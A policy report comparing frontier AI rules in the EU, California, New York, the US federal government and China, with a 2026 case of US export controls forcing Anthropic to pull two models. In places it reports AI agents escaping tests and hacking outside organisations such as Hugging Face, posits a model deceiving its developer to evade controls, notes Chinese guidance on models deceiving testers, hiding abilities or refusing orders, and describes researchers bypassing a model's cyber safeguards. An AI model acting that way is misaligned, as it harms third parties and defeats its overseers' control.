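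Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). None of the big Chinese developers is on the list.

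Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Evaluations can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which ranks these powers among the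 most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The powers do not apply to models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It describes these powers as a fallback in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the first tool of choice.

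The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a report by the news site Euractiv, called this the first use of the new powers. The Commission did not tell Euractiv who received the requests.

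The requests followed a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. OpenAI notified the EU of one, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on another, the RubyGems incident. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be to qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

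On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Brussels had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Code asks signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Act mainly regulates models on the market. If the Commission cannot establish that the Act covers such an escape, the EU's strongest enforcement powers would not apply to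 laboratory accidents with unreleased models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. American bills took that number from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later revoked. Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.

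The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

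A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for these risks, what it does about them and how it decides whether to release a model. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

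Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. The company can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives companies some incentive to promise less, because vague promises are harder to break than specific ones. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main effect may be to stop them from quietly dropping these policies.

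New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference is how quickly developers must report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

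| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10^25 operations | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for full duties | none | more than $500 million | more than $500 million |
| Safety framework | full text to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | public | public |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
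| Whistleblowers | general EU directive | own clause | no clause |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The clause does not mention disclosures to journalists. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove that it would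 have acted the same way anyway.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California law by prohibiting a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles Chinese registration, but the statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts and requires no test of the model. The law also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, so its requirements could grow without another vote of the legislature.

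The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 0.005% of revenue. A lawsuit by California would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Neither state law gives officials the power to stop a release.

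### Federal pre-emption

The US Constitution allows a federal law to override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass such a law for AI. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

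In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a light federal law that would override existing and future state laws.

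By the end of June 2026, Congress had not passed a law pre-empting state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the state laws stand unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Both state laws also allow a developer to meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state has approved that standard.

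Federal oversight of testing is largely voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. A June 2026 order created a voluntary framework for giving the government this early access, but that same month the government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. CSIS sees a deregulatory policy that reaches its limits when a model becomes unexpectedly dangerous.

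### One dangerous finding in three capitals

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model to the public in the EU, California and mainland China on 30 June. It has signed the Code of Practice and trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. On 1 June its testers find that, with safeguards off, the model can guide novices through most steps towards making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the weights are secure.

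In the EU, the developer compares the result with its own risk tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, it cannot release the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. If a new filter works and the launch goes ahead, the developer must send the AI Office its Model Report by 30 June, describing the risk with and without safeguards. The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it submits an interim report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The finding alone is not a serious incident, so no shorter deadline applies. The Office may already know about the model from the compute notification and can ask about it at any time.

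Under California law, the developer must do what its published framework prescribes for such a test result. By 30 June it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results on its website, though it may redact details that would endanger public safety. The 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents does not apply, because a test result without harm does not meet the definition. A member of the testing team who thinks the company is hiding a serious danger can report it to the attorney general.

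In Beijing, the developer must register the service, but the content assessment does not require the exercise with novices. A developer that did only what was required would therefore probably never make the finding. One that did make the finding would have no clear duty to tell the CAC before launch. If it later caught a user getting weapon instructions from the model, it would have to report this, but the Interim Measures set no deadline.

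| | Who must learn of the finding | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | AI Office | launch, or up to 15 business days later |
| Sacramento | the public, in summary | launch |
| Beijing | nobody | no deadline |

If a developer cancels a release because it considers the model too dangerous, the duties tied to launch no longer apply under EU or California law. California's government would learn of the danger only if the developer had assessed it as a risk of using the model internally. Public disclosure therefore works better for models that companies consider safe enough to sell than for those they consider too dangerous.

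Suppose instead that the model breaks out of its test environment and hacks another company, causing $20 million in damage but no injuries. Under the Code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, it might never have to report the hack, because the damage is far below $1 billion, unless the model had deceived the developer to get around the controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In China, rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Those rules are aimed at the operator whose network suffers the incident, and it is unclear what they require of a developer whose model caused it elsewhere.

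### Who decides what is safe enough

European and American lawmakers have named the catastrophic risks but let companies set most of the numerical thresholds. Two developers could therefore get the same results on the same biological tests, and one could lawfully release its model while the other held back. China's assessment, by contrast, has fixed pass marks but mostly omits catastrophic risk.

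There is a reasonable case for letting developers set their own limits. Tests for dangerous capabilities are new and change quickly, so a fixed score could be out of date within months. A developer also knows its own model better than any official. But the developer profits from the release, so it may be tempted to move the limit when a model gets close to it.

EU law partly addresses this problem by letting the AI Office read the company's reasoning, test the model itself and order changes. California's attorney general can sue over a missing document, a false statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework, but a company that honestly follows a lax framework would probably comply with SB 53. Outside evaluation could provide another check. CSIS found that earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required it, but the final versions did not. Illinois kept the requirement in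 a similar bill, SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved.

The Western rules also cover some activities that China's registration rules do not. SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so an open-weight developer has to publish the same assessments as one that sells access. Both state laws address risks from a company's internal use of its models, while the Chinese procedure exempts such use.

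These differences do not correspond closely to regime type. The EU and the US federal government both answer to voters, but the EU imposes binding duties while the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements. European rules also address content. When identifying risks, signatories of the Code must consider hateful, radicalising and false content, as well as threats to freedom of expression. But the Code does not prescribe what a model should say about the government.

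### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has made its own demands about political content. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truthfulness, includes historical accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

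The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It also objects to concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order is a form of political-content control by an elected government, and it is hard to describe as neutral because it names the ideas of one political side.

The American order has a much narrower legal reach than the Chinese rules. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and the harshest penalty is that the vendor loses the contract and pays to remove the system. A developer can refuse the terms and continue to sell the same model to everyone else. It can also meet the neutrality principle largely through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the standing instructions it gives the model. In China, a developer that rejects the political requirements cannot legally offer a chatbot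 to the public. Those requirements also protect the state and its leaders from criticism, which the American order does not do. An American company could also challenge the order in independent courts, under a constitution that limits the government's power over private speech, though the constitution leaves officials more freedom to choose what they buy.

The order could still affect the answers that ordinary users get. Developers usually train one model for all their customers, and the federal government is a valuable customer. As in China, the key terms are vague, so a cautious company might remove more than the order requires. A company could easily avoid affecting ordinary users by writing a separate set of instructions for government customers. But if it wants federal contracts, it may also worry about the public version, since the officials who award them can use that version too.

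## How concern about AI risk becomes a rule, or fails to

Scientists have warned governments about catastrophic AI risk for years. The EU, California and New York have responded with binding duties. The US federal government wrote a binding duty but withdrew it, and China has so far issued mostly guidance. Whether a warning leads to a rule depends largely on what people in power stand to gain from acting on it.

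### What rulers gain from preventing a disaster

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that every ruler wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs. In a large democracy the coalition contains millions of voters, while in a one-party state it may contain a few thousand or fewer officials, generals and business leaders.

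Rulers can keep their supporters loyal with private goods, such as cash, jobs and contracts, which only supporters receive. They can also provide public goods, such as clean air, national defence or the prevention of an AI catastrophe, which reach everyone. As the number of supporters grows, each one's share of the private goods shrinks, but a public good is still worth the same to each person.

Suppose a government has $100 million, which it can either spend on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or divide among its supporters. Each resident values the extra safety from testing at $50.

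| Supporters the ruler needs | Each supporter's share of the cash | Value of the programme to each supporter | Supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 | cash |
| 2 million | $50 | $50 | neither |
| 10 million | $10 | $50 | the programme |

If the country has 50 million residents, the programme is worth $2.5 billion to them, or 25 times its cost. A ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters still has reason to give them the cash instead.

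The theory also predicts that members of a small coalition will put up with bad policy. A challenger who takes power can pick new supporters from a large selectorate, so anyone who helps the challenger risks losing their privileges for good. An official who thinks the government is being reckless about AI may therefore keep quiet.

The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the main results do not hold with proper controls for democracy. Large coalitions usually come with free newspapers and independent courts, and it is hard to tell which of these makes governments provide public goods.

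The example also fits AI poorly, because a ruling circle can escape dirty water or bad schools by paying for better ones, but could not easily escape an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody controls. Suppose each of the 1,000 supporters would lose wealth, position and perhaps life in a catastrophe, and values these at $20 million. If they believe the programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it is worth $200,000 to each of them, twice as much as the cash. If they believe it cuts the chance by a tenth of a point, it is worth $20,000 and they will take the cash. The autocrat's decision therefore depends on what a small number of people believe about the risk.

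Voters may not reward prevention even when it benefits them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending in US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to underspend on preparedness and spend generously on relief.

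The study covers natural disasters in one country, but the problem is probably worse for AI, because after a large enough catastrophe there might be no relief to hand out. Democratic governments will have more reason to act if something such as a serious but limited accident makes the danger visible early.

### How the warning reached Chinese policy

In China, people who want rules on catastrophic risk have to persuade the leadership from inside the system. Singer, Elmgren and Guest describe this effort in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). The effort began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The group gained standing in 2023, when Chinese experts attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and prominent Chinese scientists signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

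In February 2025 the group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. These people can get a hearing from senior officials, which in China may influence policy more than a mass petition would.

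CnAISDA cannot give orders to developers, and it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions. That role may be shrinking. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, predicts that China will instead pursue AI safety abroad mainly through the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body in Shanghai.

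### Three frameworks and no duties

The warnings are easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee behind China's content tests, has published it every September since 2024. Research institutes and companies help write it, with guidance from the CAC.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already covered extreme risks. According to Geopolitechs, it mentioned attackers using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. Its countermeasures were general, and Geopolitechs compares the framework to a declaration.

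Version 2.0, in September 2025, was more practical. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the new version advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for stopping an AI system in an extreme situation. TC260 acknowledged for the first time that criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones, but it proposed little more than better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to another.

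TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further still. The committee writes in the preface that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, or helping to make itself more capable, and that its progress might outrun human prediction and control. The list of risks includes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse orders. One passage describes models that broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. An appendix gives companies a method for managing the risks of AI agents.

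Still, the committee calls innovation and development the "first priority" in its opening principles. In the same passage, its only promise on catastrophic risk is to study norms that countries could agree on.

Companies do not have to follow any of the three versions. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says officials can still measure companies against the latest one. A developer that wants the CAC's approval for its next chatbot may well take that seriously, but the CAC has not announced what it would do to companies that fall short.

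TC260 can turn this guidance into firmer rules quickly. Four months after publishing version 1.0, it drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement that version, and standards on labelling AI content were in force within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into firmer rules much faster than the United States.

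So far, concern about content has become rules more readily than concern about catastrophic risk. The national standard for testing chatbots took effect 14 months after version 1.0 appeared, but it includes no test for catastrophic risk.

### Emergency plans and the Qiushi essay

President Xi Jinping has helped spread the language of AI risk. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He repeated the call at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants governments to coordinate on AI risk and selected the quotations with that aim. But Xi's phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response did reach policy documents when TC260 reproduced it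 almost word for word in version 3.0 two months later.

Emergency planning is less advanced. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that added a passage on AI created no new duties for developers. A local official or company facing an AI system that is out of control would thus have a general procedure but little advice on that particular emergency.

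The party's theory journal, Qiushi, has meanwhile published increasingly direct warnings. In July 2026 its website ran Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face during a test. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paper clips, and reported that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also used the commentary politically, blaming the incident on America's market-led approach and accusing the EU of regulating too strictly.

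On 16 November the journal itself published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI progress, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, quoted in the November 2026 LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The editors kept the passage in a shorter version they published online on 27 November, so its inclusion was probably deliberate.

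Officials can learn from articles in Qiushi what they can safely discuss and support, which matters in a system where voicing an unapproved view can end a career. But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on international cooperation. Qing also used the essay to attack export controls and the "small circles" of countries that bypass the United Nations. An official could cite the essay to support a new safety rule or a diplomatic campaign against American chip policy.

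| Step | Date | What it covers | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | weapons knowledge, AI beyond human control | no |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | frontier risks, mainly in talks abroad | no |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | weapons data, emergency stops | no |
| Emergency guidelines | September 2025 | AI security incidents in general | no |
| Cybersecurity Law revision | January 2026 | AI development and safety in general | binding law, but no new duties for them |
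| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | self-improvement, deception, AI agents | no |
| Qiushi essay | November 2026 | threat to human survival | no |
| National AI law | planned | not settled | yes, if adopted |

### The law China has not passed

The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023. China then delayed the law and added to its existing rules piece by piece. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirms that in November 2026 the country still had no dedicated national AI law.

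The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said in July 2026 that it would speed up the AI law, IT之家 reported. On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng announced safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

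If a law required that disclosure before release, it could cover dangerous capabilities that developers find in their own laboratories, depending largely on how it defined a safety risk. Wang paired the promise with transition periods, help with compliance costs and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under looser rules. The NDRC's main job is economic growth, so it has reason to keep the burden on companies light.

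### Why the warnings stop short of rules

Even when a warning about AI reaches China's leaders, they weigh it against other concerns. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes two competing camps. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security want control over information and social order, while the NDRC and the industry ministry want companies and households to adopt AI quickly, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030. People who work on frontier risk have much less authority than either camp. Lee works for a Washington think tank concerned with American competitiveness, but Chinese documents support Lee's general account.

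In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security, particularly hostile forces that use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest. According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

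Selectorate theory would predict this ranking from a ruling circle that believes the chance of catastrophe is small. The circle already knows how a viral rumour can hurt it. But concern for its own power could lead it to take loss of control more seriously. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. Advisers who make this argument may get further than those who talk about humanity in general.

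### How companies soften the rules

Chinese developers can also push back, as they did when the CAC drafted the Interim Measures for chatbots in April 2023. The draft required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which no company could have done. Scholars held round tables and published detailed objections, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Baidu, which was preparing its own chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final text in July included many of the changes the scholars had suggested.

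The timing helped them, because ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind in AI, growth had slowed, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% that June. The Carnegie history argues that China's leaders usually loosen control of technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, Chinese companies can expect the most leniency when they are behind, which is also when they may be most tempted to cut corners on safety.

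French policy changed in much the same way. In 2022 France proposed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies should regulate themselves, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In between, the Paris start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, formerly President Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus doesn't prove that this lobbying changed France's position, but the lobbying fits the timing better than Trump's election, which came a year later.

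France did not get its way. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise of December 2023 kept them.

In California, companies had more success. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic decided after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill.

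Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security. The argument had some merit, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. But it was an argument for a different threshold, and the bill's opponents mostly wanted no such law.

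The governor then asked a group of experts for advice and, exactly a year after the veto, signed a weaker law, SB 53, which kept the safety plans but left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Wiener could try again because the veto was public, the objections were on record and he was still in the Senate. A Chinese scholar whose proposal was dropped inside a ministry, with no public decision or stated objections, would find it harder to try again.

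### What a change of government can undo

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the federal government any training run above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model, and the results of their safety tests. It was the closest the United States had come to a national rule on catastrophic AI risk. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, so he did not need a vote in Congress.

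Biden issued his executive order on AI without a vote in Congress, and Trump could revoke it the same way. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

The change of president affected other democracies too. Kraus points out that leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, never used the word "safety" in their June 2025 statement on AI. Two years earlier, they had started work on a code of conduct that covered biological threats and self-replicating models. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Kraus attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, but also to industry pressure, competition with China and growing profits from AI.

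The EU went through a milder version. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission responded that November with the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part on AI, which the EU adopted in 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. The delay suited the companies, but they also had a legitimate complaint because the technical standards were late.

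The Omnibus did not change the duties on systemic risk, even though the companies had asked to pause the general-purpose rules too. These duties affect only a few developers, most of them American, whereas the high-risk rules would have reached thousands of European businesses. That may be why the systemic-risk duties survived, but it also means they might be easier to attack if Europe had more frontier developers of its own.

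### Elections and campaign money

American developers and their investors also tried to influence who writes the next rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group, had more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supported candidates who favoured light national rules in place of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backed candidates who wanted stronger safeguards.

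Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. The news site Transformer (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

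Those local votes mostly concerned data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a count of 41 measures in 10 states, and opponents won almost all of them. Many opponents were angry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. This is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's result, because people voted on problems they could already see.

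The elections may still help produce rules on catastrophic risk. Legislators who feared a well-funded attack have seen the industry's spending fail, and they owe something to the groups that helped them win. Some developers are asking for legislation too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published a five-part proposal for it. Rivals suspect that Anthropic wants rules that smaller companies would struggle to meet.

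Any federal law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart the two presidents' public positions were two weeks after the vote, with Xi, the autocrat, asking for more regulation than Trump.

### What the public wants

*The Ipsos AI Monitor 2024*, a survey of 32 countries, found that 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

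The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is richer, better educated and more urban than the country's population. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was about everyday products, so the answers are weak evidence of whether anyone wants AI models tested for biological weapons risks.

Even a smaller gap between how worried Americans and Chinese are about AI would matter. An American politician who proposes to restrain AI companies can expect a sympathetic audience, while Chinese officials feel little public pressure to slow the technology down. Part of the difference may come from the regime, because Chinese media rarely campaign against a national priority. Chinese officials do respond to some public worries, as with the rules on AI companions.

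### Speed and durability

China's reputation for fast regulation rests on measures that ministries can issue by themselves.

| Rule | First official text | In force | Time taken | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | still in force |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months | high-risk rules delayed, systemic-risk duties kept |
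| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | October 2023 | none | revoked after 15 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | in force, but federal law could override it |

The comparison makes China look a little faster than it is. The AI Act covers uses from toys to border control, and its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, 51 months after the first proposal. The Interim Measures cover one kind of service, and their drafters could reuse a registration system that the CAC had built for recommendation algorithms. China's comprehensive AI law is a better match for the AI Act, and it has been on the agenda for three and a half years, longer than the EU took to pass the Act.

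A rule's legal form seems to matter more for its durability than the type of regime. Biden issued his order as quickly as the CAC has issued any of its rules, and it was revoked just as quickly. The AI Act took years because 27 governments and a parliament had to agree, and repealing it would require a similar agreement. The Interim Measures have outlasted Biden's order, but the party that wrote them is still in power, so they have not had to survive a change of government. The CAC and its partner ministries could rewrite them in a few months, either to add a test for dangerous capabilities or to relax the existing tests.

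## Government power to stop a model's release

Democracies, like autocracies, can halt a model by order. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models within hours, without a new law or a hearing. China has stopped companies just as abruptly, but there is no public record of it stopping an AI model over a catastrophic risk.

### How Washington withdrew two models

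On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

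The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

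Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

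Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic later tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The Council on Foreign Relations notes another possible explanation for the order, a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company.

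| Date (2026) | Event |
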